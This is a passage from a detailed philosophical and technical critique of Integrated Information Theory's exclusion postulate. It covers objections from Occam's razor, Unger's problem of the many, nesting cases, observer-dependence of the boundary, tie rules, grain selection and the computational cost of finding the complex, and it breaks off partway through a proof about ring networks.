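Another defense of exclusion appeals to Occam's razor, the maxim that one shouldn't assume more things than necessary. Oizumi and colleagues used a causal version, that one shouldn't multiply causes without need, to give each mechanism a single cause and a single effect. Tononi (2015) applied the razor to whole systems in the encyclopedia article *Integrated information theory*, arguing that it is simpler to suppose a system of units has one cause–effect structure, the most irreducible one, than many overlapping structures that make no further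 difference.

Moon finds the argument from Occam's razor half successful. If there can be only one cause, it makes sense to choose the most irreducible. But the razor rules out only unnecessary causes, and two may be necessary. To get from "as few as possible" to "exactly one", IIT's proponents have to show that the other candidates do nothing.

Parsimony applies to laws as well as things. Exclusion means fewer conscious beings but a more complicated law. "Every integrated set is conscious" is a shorter rule than "every integrated set is conscious unless it overlaps one that scores higher". Someone who prefers simple laws could use Occam's razor to argue against exclusion.

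To show that the losing sets do nothing, defenders can argue that they would count the same causal power twice:

1. A conscious whole must make a difference of its own.
2. The most irreducible set already makes every difference that its units make.
3. An overlapping set could make a difference only by using the same power again.
4. So the overlapping set makes no difference of its own and is not a conscious whole.

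Moon reasons this way about mechanisms when he writes that no causal work is left for the less irreducible causes. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a similar argument famous in the debate about mental causation. He asked what is left for the mind to do if events in the brain are enough to raise an arm.

The claim that the winning set makes all the causal difference is most plausible for the smaller sets inside it. It fails for larger sets and for sets that overlap the winner only partly. The pair aB doesn't include C, so it can't make the difference that C makes, whereas the trio aBC can. IIT's own measure supports this, since the trio's φs of 0.13 means that even its weakest cut destroys something that its parts don't do on their own.

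Sets can also share power without anyone counting it twice. A tabletop's weight is part of the whole table's weight, and this is double counting only if someone adds the two together. No step of the theory adds the φs of overlapping sets. IIT itself allows overlap within a complex, where one unit can contribute to many subsets at once. A complex of *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, one for each subset, so a ten-unit complex can have 1,023, all of them real parts of one experience. A defender would say that each distinction counts only for what it adds beyond its own parts, but one could say the same of aBC's 0.13.

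### Is the postulate ad hoc?

Some critics suspect that Tononi added exclusion to avoid embarrassing results, a charge that Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, credits to Schwitzgebel. Without exclusion, IIT would imply that the United States is conscious, since its citizens exchange a great deal of information. Cerullo adds that the axiom stretches the fact that a person has one experience at a time beyond its meaning. He also calls the axiom untestable, because nobody could find out whether they were part of another conscious being.

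Cerullo gives exclusion only one paragraph. His main target is what he calls "information exclusion", the different idea that how conscious a system is depends on how many alternatives it rules out. Another of his arguments bears on the choice of φs. He invents a deliberately trivial theory in which consciousness is information that circulates in loops, and he scores a system by comparing the circulation in the whole with the circulation left after a minimal partition. This theory gives the same results as IIT for the cerebellum and for split-brain patients. So even if some maximum picks out the conscious part of a brain, those cases don't show that it is a maximum of integrated information.

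Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2022), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, also call exclusion ad hoc. Their main claim is that Φ measures how efficiently a network spreads information through itself, which they think is different from consciousness. They conclude that IIT's proponents must attribute consciousness to electrical power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks. Tononi, Boly and colleagues (2022), in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured*, reply that the article misrepresents the theory's foundations. They say that integrated information has nothing to do with information transfer, and that only select physical substrates can support consciousness.

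Under the exclusion postulate, a social network is not conscious if each person's brain contains a complex with more φs than the network has. Tononi and Koch state that groups of individuals are not conscious. The same comparison can't be made for a power grid, which contains no brains. Whether a grid is conscious depends on its own φs and on the φs of the sets that overlap it.

The history somewhat supports the critics who call exclusion ad hoc, since Tononi's earlier definitions allowed overlap and he introduced the ban and its axiom at about the same time. But a late addition can still be right, and exclusion is not purely ad hoc, because it also settles the scale at which a system is conscious. A better objection is that neither the axiom nor the principle of maximal existence supports the ban on overlap unless one already assumes it.

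### The problem of the many

The case for exclusion looks better when one considers what happens without it. In *The Problem of the Many* (1980), the philosopher Peter Unger asked how many clouds there are when there seems to be one in the sky. A cloud is a collection of droplets that thins out gradually. Removing one droplet from the edge leaves a collection that is an equally good candidate for being the cloud, and there are millions of such collections. It seems to follow that there are either millions of clouds or none. The same reasoning applies to tables and people.

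According to Tononi and Koch, 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum. Leaving out any one of the other 17 billion gives 17 billion candidates that are almost identical. If each is conscious, one brain contains 17 billion subjects. The philosopher David Lewis answered the original puzzle about clouds by pointing out that the clouds overlap almost completely, so people can reasonably count them as one. This works well for clouds, where little depends on the count, but it is less satisfying for subjects, because whether a second being is in pain doesn't seem to depend on how people count. Unger later found the mental version so hard to accept that he took it as a reason to think that a person is not a physical thing.

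Exclusion gives a direct answer to Unger's problem. Barring ties, one candidate has the highest φs, and only that one is conscious. The drawback is that a tiny difference in φs can determine whether a set has an experience. The winning set may have only slightly higher φs than a set that differs from it by one neuron in 17 billion, but the second set has no experience.

Other rules avoid this, and they give different results for the three overlapping sets in the small network.

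| Rule | Conscious sets, if a scores 0.04, aB 0.17 and aBC 0.13 |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | aB |
| A threshold, say 0.1, with overlap allowed | aB and aBC |
| Any φs above zero | a, aB and aBC |
| No fact about the border | Something here is conscious, but nothing settles which set |

The philosopher James Blackmon and others have argued that the theory should allow conscious systems to overlap. It could do this by counting every set whose integrated information exceeds some threshold as conscious, which would still exclude weakly integrated sets. But the axioms don't specify the threshold. If it is well below the highest score in a brain, many near-copies of the highest-scoring set will probably exceed it, and the brain will again contain Unger's crowd of conscious systems. If it is high enough to leave only one set in a human brain, it may leave none in the brain of a less integrated animal.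 A tiny difference in score could also still determine whether a set near the threshold is conscious.

The simplest rule counts **every integrated set** as a subject, and its only sharp cutoff is at zero integration. It implies an enormous number of subjects, many of them sharing nearly all of their neurons. When a person says "I am in pain", it would be unclear which subject is speaking, and anyone who cares about the amount of suffering in the world would need a way to count them. Tononi and Boly already accept large numbers of very simple conscious things, since they expect many tiny complexes outside the main one. But these complexes, which they call "ontological dust", do not overlap the person.

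Perhaps there is no fact about exactly where a conscious being ends, just as there is no fact about which pebble is the last one on a mountain. Philosophers who think consciousness can be vague may find this acceptable. Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, raises a difficulty for the related view that there is no fact about when consciousness first appeared. This is hard to make sense of if consciousness is something new in the world, over and above the physical facts. The same worry applies to there being no fact about who has it. Accepting a vague border would also mean giving up IIT's claim that the substrate of consciousness is definite, which is the best supported part of the postulate.

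*Taking Time Seriously in Tononi's Integrated Information Theory* offers a different kind of replacement by adding an axiom about the passage of time, drawn from Alfred North Whitehead's process philosophy. It uses this axiom to determine the boundary of a conscious being at each moment.

### Conscious wholes inside conscious wholes

The anti-nesting principle forbids one conscious being from having another as a part. The exclusion postulate implies this principle and also forbids partial overlap. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who proposed in the 1960s that mental states are functional states of an organism, gave an early version of the anti-nesting principle. He added the condition that no organism capable of feeling pain can consist of parts that feel pain in the same way, to keep a swarm of bees from counting as a single subject of pain.

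Eric Schwitzgebel attacks the principle in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). He argues that materialists pick out conscious beings by features such as complex, responsive and self-monitoring behavior, and that the United States has these features. A materialist could reply that a country can't be conscious because its citizens are, but Schwitzgebel finds this unmotivated. He asks the reader to imagine a tiny conscious organism becoming part of someone's brain. If one conscious being can't contain another, the person might instantly stop being conscious while still walking, talking and describing her experiences as before.

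Cerullo repeats the case as an objection to IIT, explaining that the larger entity, brain plus organism, takes priority over the brain. This misreads the theory, which gives no priority to size. If the organism scores higher than any set it shares with the brain, it excludes those sets, but the rest of the brain doesn't overlap the organism and can still form a complex. If brain and organism together score highest, they become one complex, and the organism loses its separate experience. The person loses consciousness only if every well-integrated set in her brain needs the organism's units.

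The philosopher Ned Block had already described a similar case in 1978. A traveler moves to a part of the universe where matter is made of tiny intelligent beings, whose spaceships behave exactly like elementary particles. Over the years, as she eats and breathes, this matter replaces all the matter in her body. Her brain works as it always did, and Block thought it obvious that she would remain conscious. Under exclusion, if the beings have more integrated information than any set of elements spanning her brain, they stay conscious and she does not. If her brain has more, the beings lose consciousness, even though they steer their ships exactly as before.

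In a 2014 blog post, Schwitzgebel put a similar case to Tononi. He imagined a large election in which the voters come to have more integrated information together than any one of them has alone. Every voter would then lose consciousness, and none would behave differently. This is possible in principle, but very unlikely in a real election under the current measure. The links between voters are weak compared with those inside a brain, so cutting them would make little difference.

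François Kammerer (2015) replied to Schwitzgebel with a narrower ban on nesting. Roughly, he proposed that a whole is not conscious if it owes its organization to its parts' conscious thoughts about that organization. This rules out a conscious United States, because citizens think about laws and votes, but it leaves Block's traveler conscious if the tiny beings know nothing about brains. IIT's proponents can't use this reply, because their rule depends on scores and not on what the parts are thinking about. They have to accept that a being could lose its experience while its behavior stayed the same. Tononi and Boly already accept that experience and behavior can occur without each other, under the slogan "doing without being", so for them these cases are surprising consequences of the theory, but for someone who doesn't already accept the theory, the cases are evidence against the ban on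 overlap.

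## Does everyone who analyses a system get the same boundary?

Two analysts who agree on the transition probability matrix, the present state and the version of the formula will find the same complex, because the rest is arithmetic. Albantakis, Tononi and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the quality and quantity of an experience "must be observer-independent and cannot be arbitrary". For that to hold, the analyst can't be free to choose those inputs.

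### Can information exist without an observer?

The philosopher John Searle argued that no theory of this kind could succeed, because information exists only relative to an observer. He made the argument in the *New York Review of Books* in 2013, in a review of a book on consciousness by Christof Koch. In his view, the rings of a felled tree are just rings until someone uses them to work out the tree's age. If information already requires a conscious mind, it can't explain what consciousness is.

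Koch and Tononi replied in the same journal that IIT uses "information" to mean a difference that a system makes to itself, which nobody has to read. This is a good answer as far as the probabilities go. If B copies A, B will follow A whether or not anyone knows it. IIT also treats all possible states as equally likely instead of using the frequencies that somebody happened to record. Even the critics Barrett and Mediano (2019) agree with this choice, arguing in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that any other starting distribution would depend on arbitrary information held by the observer.

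But the answer applies only once someone has described the system as a set of units with definite states. For example, a transistor has a voltage, and an engineer decides which voltages count as "on". Several details like this have to be settled before any set of units can have the highest φs.

| What must be settled | How IIT settles it |
|---|---|
| Units, their possible states, and the time step | The description that gives the complex the highest φs |
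| Starting probabilities | Every possible state is equally likely |
| Background units | Fixed in their present state for effects, averaged over for causes |
| Measure | The φs formula, which IIT's authors base on the postulates |
| Ties | A separate rule for each kind of tie |

A transition probability matrix requires units, states and a time step. The other items matter once an analyst has the matrix, and they are easier to assess.

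### The background and the formula

The treatment of background units can greatly change a score. Suppose A copies B, B turns on only if A and C were both on, and C behaves like a coin toss. Only C is currently on. The 2022 preprint of IIT 4.0 fixes C as on, so B copies A, and {A, B} has a φs of 2. The 2023 journal version instead uses the states C could have been in one step earlier. Three earlier states of the system could have led to the present one, and C was on in only one of them. This makes A's influence on B much weaker on the cause side, and φs drops to about 0.16. {A, B} would therefore exclude an overlapping set with a φs of 1 under the earlier rule, but be excluded by it under the later one.

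The later rule is better motivated, since the present state of C can't have influenced what B did a moment ago. Tononi's group still used it in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024), which also averages over the background, given its present state.

The formula has changed too. Albantakis and colleagues defend their use of the intrinsic difference by saying that it is the only way of comparing two probability distributions that has three properties that fit the postulates. This doesn't settle the rest of the formula for φs, which includes the correction for the size of a cut, the choice of the smaller of the cause and effect values, and the rules for ties. In 2025, Mayner and colleagues kept the intrinsic difference but changed φs, and under their version a pair of perfect copiers is no longer a complex.

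Revising a formula does not make a boundary depend on the observer, just as Einstein's correction of Newton did not make Mercury's orbit depend on astronomers. There may be one correct measure that IIT's developers have not yet found. But the choice of measure matters a lot in the meantime. Barrett and Mediano cite simulations in which variant measures of integrated information behaved very differently even on small networks. Any current claim about where a conscious being's boundary lies relies on a particular version of the theory.

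### When overlapping sets tie

If two overlapping systems tie for the highest φs, Marshall and colleagues say that neither is definite and that they "exclude each other". The search drops both and continues with the remaining candidates. Albantakis and colleagues describe this as choosing the next best unique system.

In the network of A, B and C, a tie can remove every set with a positive score. Suppose C copies B instead of tossing a coin, and all three units are on. Under the 2023 formula, {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, B, C} all have a φs of 2, and every other set scores zero. The tied sets all share B, so the search drops all three. If B had simply copied A, the pair {A, B} would have been a complex with the same φs of 2. The first result is hard to reconcile with *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), which claims that any substrate condenses into non-overlapping complexes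 that cover it completely.

A tie can also let a set with a much lower φs become a complex. Suppose {P, Q} and {Q, R} each have a φs of 3, {P, Q, R} has 1, and all other sets have less. Once the search has dropped the two tied pairs, {P, Q, R} has the highest remaining φs, so it becomes a complex. But it overlaps two sets with three times its φs, which conflicts with the principle that what exists is what exists the most. Under the stricter definition, which requires a complex to have a higher φs than every set overlapping it, nothing in this network is conscious.

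The published algorithm removes every tied set that overlaps another tied set. If {P, Q}, {Q, R} and {R, S} all tie, it removes all three. Another rule could remove only {Q, R} and keep {P, Q} and {R, S}, which share no units.

Exact ties usually require exact symmetry. They are easy to produce in networks of identical logic gates, but two sets of neurons in a living brain are very unlikely to have precisely the same φs. The tie rule is the same for everyone, so ties do not make the boundary depend on the observer. The postulate requires a definite substrate, which gives some support for dropping the tied sets. But choosing the next best set instead is a convention that IIT's axioms do not justify.

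Ties can also arise while scoring a single candidate. If cause states tie, the analyst uses the one that gives the higher φs, as with tied cuts. If both give the same φs, the tie can't affect the boundary, and Marshall and colleagues see no need to resolve it. In one of their four-unit networks, two earlier states tied as the cause and gave the same φs. The choice between them could still affect the experience, because it determines which distinctions count toward Φ.

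### Multiple answers in IIT 3.0

In the 2014 version of the theory, IIT 3.0, ties within a system caused more trouble. Oizumi and colleagues allowed each mechanism only one cause and one effect, but Moon points out that several candidates can tie for most irreducible. The theory then doesn't determine which one contributes to the experience. This is the problem of underdetermined qualia, where "qualia" are the felt qualities of an experience. Moon credits Krohn and Ostwald, who analyzed the theory's calculations in 2017, with first raising the problem systematically.

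Moon's problem is about the content of an experience, but in IIT 3.0 it could also affect the boundary. IIT 3.0 ranked candidate systems by Φ, which depended on the causes and effects of the mechanisms inside each candidate. An arbitrary choice between two tied causes could therefore change a candidate's Φ, and with it which candidate ranked highest.

Jake Hanson and Sara Walker wrote an algorithm that finds every value of Φ consistent with the theory's definitions (*On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, 2023). For the published examples they checked, the reported Φ was one of many equally valid values. Often the same system in the same state had both zero and positive values of Φ, so the theory did not determine whether it was conscious.

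IIT 4.0 removes this threat to the boundary because φs does not depend on the mechanisms inside a candidate system. Whole systems can still tie, but the rule for ties gives every analyst the same result.

### Choosing the grain by maximization

The units were given in these examples, but in a brain the scale of the units, the time step and the number of states each unit can have are all open. An analyst could give a neuron two states, silent or firing at least once in a tenth of a second, or 256 states, one for each number of spikes from 0 to 255.

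Albantakis and colleagues admit that in practice a causal model is neither complete nor made of the smallest possible units. Researchers choose a model that captures what they want to explain. In principle, though, exclusion also applies to the choice of grain, and the real grain is the one at which the complex has the highest φs.

Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) report in *Can the macro beat the micro?* that an earlier measure of causal power could be higher at the macro level than at the finest grain, even though the finest grain leaves nothing out. A coarse unit can be more reliable than its parts, much as an average is steadier than the individual measurements. According to *Shannon information and integrated information*, the units of a complex should typically be macro units, each consisting of many micro units.

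A group of parts can be a macro unit only if it has a higher φs than any smaller set inside it, though a larger set around it may score higher. Without this condition, an analyst could create causal power from nothing by grouping unrelated parts. Among the groupings that meet the condition, the real one is whichever gives the whole complex the highest φs, even if its units would have scored higher under another grouping.

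To score a macro description, an analyst starts from the finer table and follows four steps listed by Mayner and colleagues. The analyst discounts the fine connections from outside the system, extends the table to sequences of several updates, averages over the background, and then compresses the results into probabilities for the macro states.

Tononi's group published a minimal example in 2024 with two units, A and B. Each turns on with a probability of 0.95 if both were on, 0.06 if only the other was on, and 0.05 otherwise. An analyst can treat them as two units or as a single macro unit, α, which is on only when both are on. Under the 2023 formula, α has the higher φs, so under the theory the system is one unit with two states rather than two separate units.

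Mayner and colleagues rescored this example with their 2025 formula, varying the error rate p, which was 0.05 in the original. The single unit α now wins only if p is above 0.096. At 0.05, the two separate units win, probably because the new formula requires a unit to leave itself alternatives and α leaves itself hardly any. Once α is off, it turns on at most three times in a thousand steps at that error rate.

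The gates behaved the same way in both analyses. Both descriptions also cover the same matter, so the outer edge of the system did not move. But IIT derives a system's experience from the causal structure among its units, and one unit cannot have the structure that two units have. The revision therefore changed the experience that the theory assigns to this system. The grain is as sensitive to the choice of formula as the outer edge is.

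### The coarse-graining problem

If the grain with the highest φs determines the experience, finer physical differences don't affect it. This creates what Mørch, in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, calls the coarse-graining problem. For example, if integrated information peaks at the grain of neurons, IIT implies that a brain with silicon neurons that behave exactly like ordinary ones has the same experience as an ordinary brain.

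Russellian panpsychism, named after Bertrand Russell, holds that physics describes only how things relate to one another, and that consciousness is what those things are like in themselves. A physical difference between carbon and silicon must then come with a difference in experience somewhere. This conflicts with IIT. According to IIT, the physical difference doesn't affect the experience of the whole brain, and it can't affect the atoms' experiences either, because exclusion implies that atoms inside a complex don't have any.

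One of Mørch's two suggestions for reconciling the theories is to ban overlap only within a single grain, and to allow consciousness at a coarser grain only if it has more integrated information than every finer one. A person would still be one subject at the grain of neurons, but the particles in her brain would keep small experiences of their own. The same matter would then have several correct boundaries. Mørch points out that someone might then experience a uniform patch of green that is really made up of tiny experiences of blue and yellow, which conflicts with many philosophers' view that an experience can't differ from how it seems.

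Her other suggestion keeps a single boundary and lets the fine structure affect the quality of an experience without changing the experience's structure. The person with a silicon brain would distinguish the same number of colors, but might see colors no one else can imagine. Mørch concedes that it is unclear how a quality could encode physical structure.

She also doesn't think IIT can drop the choice of grain. She argues that, at the grain of particles, a brain would have less integrated information than the individual neurons, molecules or atoms in it, so billions of these would be conscious instead of the person. Nobody has calculated these values for a real brain, but if she is right, the choice of grain determines whether a head contains one subject or billions, so it is crucial that nature fixes the grain.

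### Is the maximum defined for real physical systems?

Barrett and Mediano accept that a physical system could have a maximum that nobody can calculate. They object that the theory does not define one for most physical systems, and they give three reasons, all directed at IIT 3.0.

The 2014 measure needed a distance between states. With units that are either on or off, an analyst can count how many differ. With units that have many states, there are several reasonable distances, and nothing in the system determines which to use. The formula for φs in IIT 4.0 removes this problem because it compares only probabilities of the same state, so it needs no distance.

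Many physical quantities are also continuous. A neuron's membrane potential, the voltage across its outer membrane, has no precise upper or lower limit. If the range is unlimited, the values can't all be equally likely, so the starting probabilities are undefined. An analyst could sort the voltages into bins, but would have to choose where each bin begins and ends. Under IIT, the analyst would use the bins that give the highest φs. That works only if φs stops growing as the bins get finer, which nobody has shown.

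The remaining reason was memory. IIT's table gives the probability of the next state from the present state alone, so a system whose past also matters does not fit. Barrett and Mediano use the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step on a coin toss. Suppose an analyst records only whether the number is above some threshold. A number one step above the threshold has an even chance of leaving the "above" state on the next step, while a number further up cannot leave it that soon. The probability of staying above therefore depends on where the number is likely to be, which the analyst cannot tell from the recorded state.

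The number in the example has no upper limit, so the positions above the threshold cannot all be equally likely. If there were a limit and they were equally likely, the probability of staying above the threshold would depend on how many positions there were. It would be 0.95 with ten positions above it and 0.9995 with a thousand. Brains also have memory at many levels, from the electrical activity of the scalp down to the currents through single channels in cell membranes. Since the theory has to compare all grains, Barrett and Mediano conclude that one grain with memory is enough to leave the maximum undefined.

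Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, find that the problems of memory and continuity persist in IIT 4.0. They consider a repair that Kleiner and Tull suggested in 2021, which uses the system's whole future path as well as its next state, but reply that IIT still has to cut the system and work out how one part would behave if another part's state were unknown. In a system with memory, probabilities for the other part's present states are not enough to determine this.

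The method for macro units suggests a better reply to the problem of memory. It calculates a coarse grain's table from the finest grain's table, so it works even if the coarse description has memory. If the finest level has a finite number of states and no memory, every coarser grain gets a definite table. In the coin-toss example, this would work if the number had a limited range.

But this reply only works if the world has a finest level, as IIT explicitly assumes. The best confirmed theories in physics, such as general relativity and the standard model of particle physics, describe continuous fields that change in continuous time. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues grant that space and time might be discrete at the Planck scale, the tiny scale where the quantum effects of gravity matter, but note that IIT does not use this possibility to justify its discrete units.

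Barrett and Mediano suggest rebuilding the theory in terms of fields, and argue that a formula for fields would remove the need to compare grains. The electromagnetic field is the most promising candidate, because it can form complex configurations. So far this is only a proposal. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether anyone can revise the theory so that it is both well defined and compatible with physics. Even if someone did, they would still have to prove that the revised formula is the only one consistent with the axioms.

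### What depends on the analyst

Given a causal model, the boundary does not depend on the observer. Anyone who applies the same version of IIT to the same units, states, time step and table of transition probabilities will find the same complexes, even when there is a tie. Searle's objection fails here because what the units would do if someone set them to a given state does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

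In any analysis that people can carry out today, the causal model itself depends on the observer. Researchers choose neurons and milliseconds because these suit their instruments and questions, and other choices can produce a different complex. IIT's rule for the grain would remove this freedom if the world had a finest level with finitely many states and no memory. Without such a level, the theory as it stands defines no maximum, so analysts have no boundary to agree on. Searle's worry would then still apply in a narrower form, because someone would have to decide which physical differences count as different states.

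## Can the boundary be computed for a real system?

For a system with a finite transition probability matrix, a program could find the maximum of integrated information, but it would take far too long. The objection that the maximum is uncomputable even in principle is therefore mistaken for such systems. Barrett and Mediano make a different objection, that IIT defines no maximum for most physical systems.

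### Uncomputable or only slow?

If a system has finitely many units, each with finitely many states, a program can list every candidate set, try every cut of each one, and keep the set with the highest φs. The list is finite, so the program eventually stops with the right answer. If every probability is a ratio of whole numbers, the program can also detect exact ties, because comparing two scores then reduces to comparing whole numbers.

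The choice of grain complicates this a little. There are finitely many ways to group the units, but a macro unit's time step can span any number of updates. The program would be guaranteed to stop only if someone proved that steps beyond a certain length never give the highest integrated information.

In 2014, Phil Maguire and colleagues argued in *Is Consciousness Computable?* that a computer can't model a unified consciousness. They replaced IIT's measure with one from algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in something as the length of the shortest program that produces it. They proved that complete integration without losing information requires functions that no program can calculate. This result doesn't apply to φs, which compares probabilities in a table.

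### Counting the work

A collection of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 candidate sets, and scoring each one requires a separate search for its minimum partition. The last column below shows the number of cuts that IIT 4.0 allows for the full set of units, counting cuts that sever the same connections only once.

| Units | Candidate sets | Different cuts of the full set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 22 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,061 |
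| 10 | 1,023 | About 40 million |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

For ten units, checking all the candidates means trying about 117 million cuts. The worm *C. elegans* has a tiny nervous system of 302 neurons, but they form about 10⁹¹ candidate sets. A computer that scored a billion billion sets per second would need more than 10⁵⁵ times the age of the universe to score them all, not counting the search for the right grain.

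The matrix can also be too large to write down, since it has a row for every state of the system. The physicist Max Tegmark points out in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) that 300 on/off units have more possible states than there are particles in our universe. This problem is milder when each unit has few inputs, because a small table for each unit is enough, but the search is still necessary.

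### What the software can do

Most published calculations use PyPhi, a free program from Tononi's group. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017) give its running time for n units as proportional to n · 53ⁿ, so each additional unit multiplies the time by more than 53. If a network of eight units took a minute, one of nine would take about an hour and one of ten about two and a half days. The practical limit is about 10 to 12 units.

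These figures are for IIT 3.0, which ranked candidates by Φ. The program had to work out every candidate's full causal structure, and then do so again for every cut. IIT 4.0 doesn't require this, because φs doesn't depend on that structure. But IIT 4.0 allows many more cuts. IIT 3.0 allowed only one-way cuts into two parts, and a ten-unit system has about a thousand of these.

One of PyPhi's shortcuts is exact. If one unit in a candidate has no path to another, a one-way cut can separate them without losing anything, so the candidate's score is zero and the program skips it. This helps with sparse networks but does little for a densely connected brain.

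Other shortcuts are approximations, such as checking only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest. In IIT 3.0, this can overestimate Φ but not underestimate it, because the true minimum might be at a cut the program didn't try. The result is therefore only an upper limit on a candidate's Φ. Showing that one candidate has the highest Φ requires a lower limit on its Φ that is higher than the upper limit on each rival's.

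### Faster searches with simpler measures

Researchers analyzing real brain recordings usually replace φs with a simpler measure. The computation has three parts: evaluating one cut of a set, finding the set's weakest cut, and comparing sets. Different methods speed up different parts.

Tegmark describes a measure for continuous data, such as voltages, that assumes the values follow bell curves. The time needed to evaluate a cut then grows only with the cube of the number of variables. Finding the weakest cut still takes exponential time.

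In *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, Hidaka and Oizumi speed up the search for the weakest cut. They use mutual information, which measures how much the state of one part of a system reveals about the state of another. The earliest version of IIT also used this measure. Mutual information is submodular, meaning roughly that adding an element to a small set makes at least as much difference as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. This lets an algorithm by Maurice Queyranne find the weakest two-way split without trying every split. For 100 elements, it needs around a million evaluations instead of about 6 × 10²⁹.

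*Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2018) applied the algorithm to measures that are not submodular, and it still found the weakest cut "in a nearly perfect manner". This test shows that the search works for those measures, but not that the measures agree with φs. Díaz-Arancibia, Guerrero and colleagues (2026) put the limit of existing methods at about 15 to 20 variables and recast the search as an optimization problem on a graph.

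*Efficient search for informational cores in complex systems* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2020) compares sets using another property of mutual information. The loss at a given cut never falls when more elements join either side. Suppose the weakest cut of a whole network loses 5 bits. Any smaller set with elements on both sides of that cut loses at most 5 bits there, so only sets entirely on one side can score higher than the whole network. The program therefore splits the network at its weakest cut, then splits each piece the same way until only single elements remain. This takes n − 1 splits for n elements, so the method can handle networks of several hundred.

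φs lacks this property because of dilution. Suppose that a cut through three fully determined units loses 2 bits on the effect side. Now add a fourth unit that enters its expected state only 60% of the time and that the cut doesn't affect. The loss at the same cut falls to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 bits. The smaller set can therefore outscore the larger one even though the larger one's weakest cut runs through it, and a search that split the network there would miss the complex.

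### Do the simpler measures find the same boundary?

Mutual information can select a different core than φs, even in a very small network. In a three-unit network where A and B copy each other and C copies A, φs selects {A, B}. If an investigator repeatedly starts this network in a random state and records it after one step, B and C always agree because both have just copied A, so they share one bit of mutual information. A and B share none, because each has copied the other's random starting state. Mutual information therefore selects {B, C}, two units that have no direct effect on each other.

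Measures that also use the network's changes over time can avoid this particular mistake. In 2019, Sevenius Nilsen, Juel and Marshall compared various substitutes with the Φ of IIT 3.0 in simulated networks of three to six units. Approximations that followed the definition closely were accurate but saved little computing time. Some faster measures correlated fairly well with the highest Φ that a network reached in any state, but they identified networks with low Φ better than those with high Φ. This limits their use for exclusion, which depends on ranking the best candidates correctly. They were also tested against Φ, whereas the boundary now depends on φs.

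Results from real brains look encouraging but are hard to interpret. In a study publicized by Japan's science and technology agency (JST 2022), Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi searched a map of a mouse's brain for cores, which are sets of regions with strong two-way connections. The strongest cores included much of the cortex and thalamus but not the cerebellum, as IIT would predict. *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness* reports a similar analysis of human brain scans. The central cores were mostly cortical and tended to include regions where electrical stimulation had changed what people perceived.

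These findings support the idea, accepted by many theories, that two-way interaction matters for consciousness. They don't show whether the set with the highest φs is the conscious one, because nobody calculated φs. *The ambiguous feeling between “mine” and “not-mine” measured by integrated information theory* studied an illusion in which people feel that a rubber hand is their own, and it too looked for cores in recorded data. It acknowledges that the link between such cores and conscious experience "remains to be demonstrated".

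### Upper bounds

Another approach is to prove limits on the scores without calculating them. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, show that a set of s on/off units, with s at least two, can have a φs of at most s(s − 1), the number of possible connections between different units. The perfect copiers A and B reach this limit, with a φs of 2.

The upper bound on φs can rule out some competing sets. If a set has a φs of 4, no overlapping pair can score higher, because a pair scores at most 2. An overlapping trio could, since its limit is 6. In the noisy networks of the IIT papers, however, scores are often below 0.2, so the limit of 2 doesn't rule out even pairs.

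Most of Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's bounds are for Φ, the sum over distinctions and relations. Five units allow about two billion relations and ten units about 10³⁰⁸, but a formula can add up their values without listing them. The distinctions can't all reach their individual maximums, because they share units. If a subset reaches its maximum, no smaller subset inside it can reach its own maximum over any of the same units.

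Zaeemzadeh and Tononi hope that Φ differs so much between systems that rough estimates will be enough. They expect enormous values in the densely connected areas at the back of the cortex, and very low ones in the cerebellum and in computers. If the boundaries of each complex were already known, such estimates might show which systems have rich experiences. The estimates would not locate the boundaries, because candidate systems are compared by φs, whose upper limit grows only with the square of the number of units.

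### Settling a boundary by proof

Arnaud Mayeux's *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* avoids the search for one family of networks, the odd-counting rings, in which each unit reads itself and its next two clockwise neighbours. Mayeux has to show that if the number of units N is at least 8 and not divisible by 3, the whole ring scores at least 4 and every proper part scores below 4.

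The proof works because the information lost to a cut is easy to count. Noise on one of a unit's inputs lowers the unit's probability of reaching its expected next state from 1 to ½, a loss of one bit. Noise on its other inputs causes no further loss. On the effect side, the loss in bits therefore equals the number of units that lose at least one input, which Mayeux calls damaged units. The cause side gives the same number if every state of the ring has exactly one possible predecessor, which is true when N is not divisible by 3.

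The minimum partition is the cut with the fewest damaged units per severed connection. For a ring of eight units, Mayeux's results give these figures:

| Damaged units | Connections severed, at most | Lowest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.115 |
| 4, with the ring in three arcs | 36 | 0.111 |

The cut in the last row divides the ring into arcs of two, three and three units, and severs every connection between arcs except those from one arc to one of its neighbours. It has a lower ratio than any cut that damages three units or fewer. The minimum partition must therefore damage at least four units, so φs is at least 4. Mayeux states the bound as "more than 4" but proves only "at least 4", which is enough.

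The argument that a part S must score below 4 is shorter. Let s be the number of units in S. A single unit scores zero here, so we can assume s is at least two.

1. Some unit is missing from S while its counterclockwise neighbour is in S. Starting from that neighbour and going backwards, collect half of the units of S into a block (rounding down), and sever the block's inputs from the rest of S.
2. Units in the block read only units further clockwise, so only the one next to the gap can read a unit of S outside the block. At most one unit is damaged.
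3. The cut severs at least (s² − 1)/4 possible connections. Its ratio is therefore at most 4/(s² − 1), and the minimum partition's ratio can't be higher.
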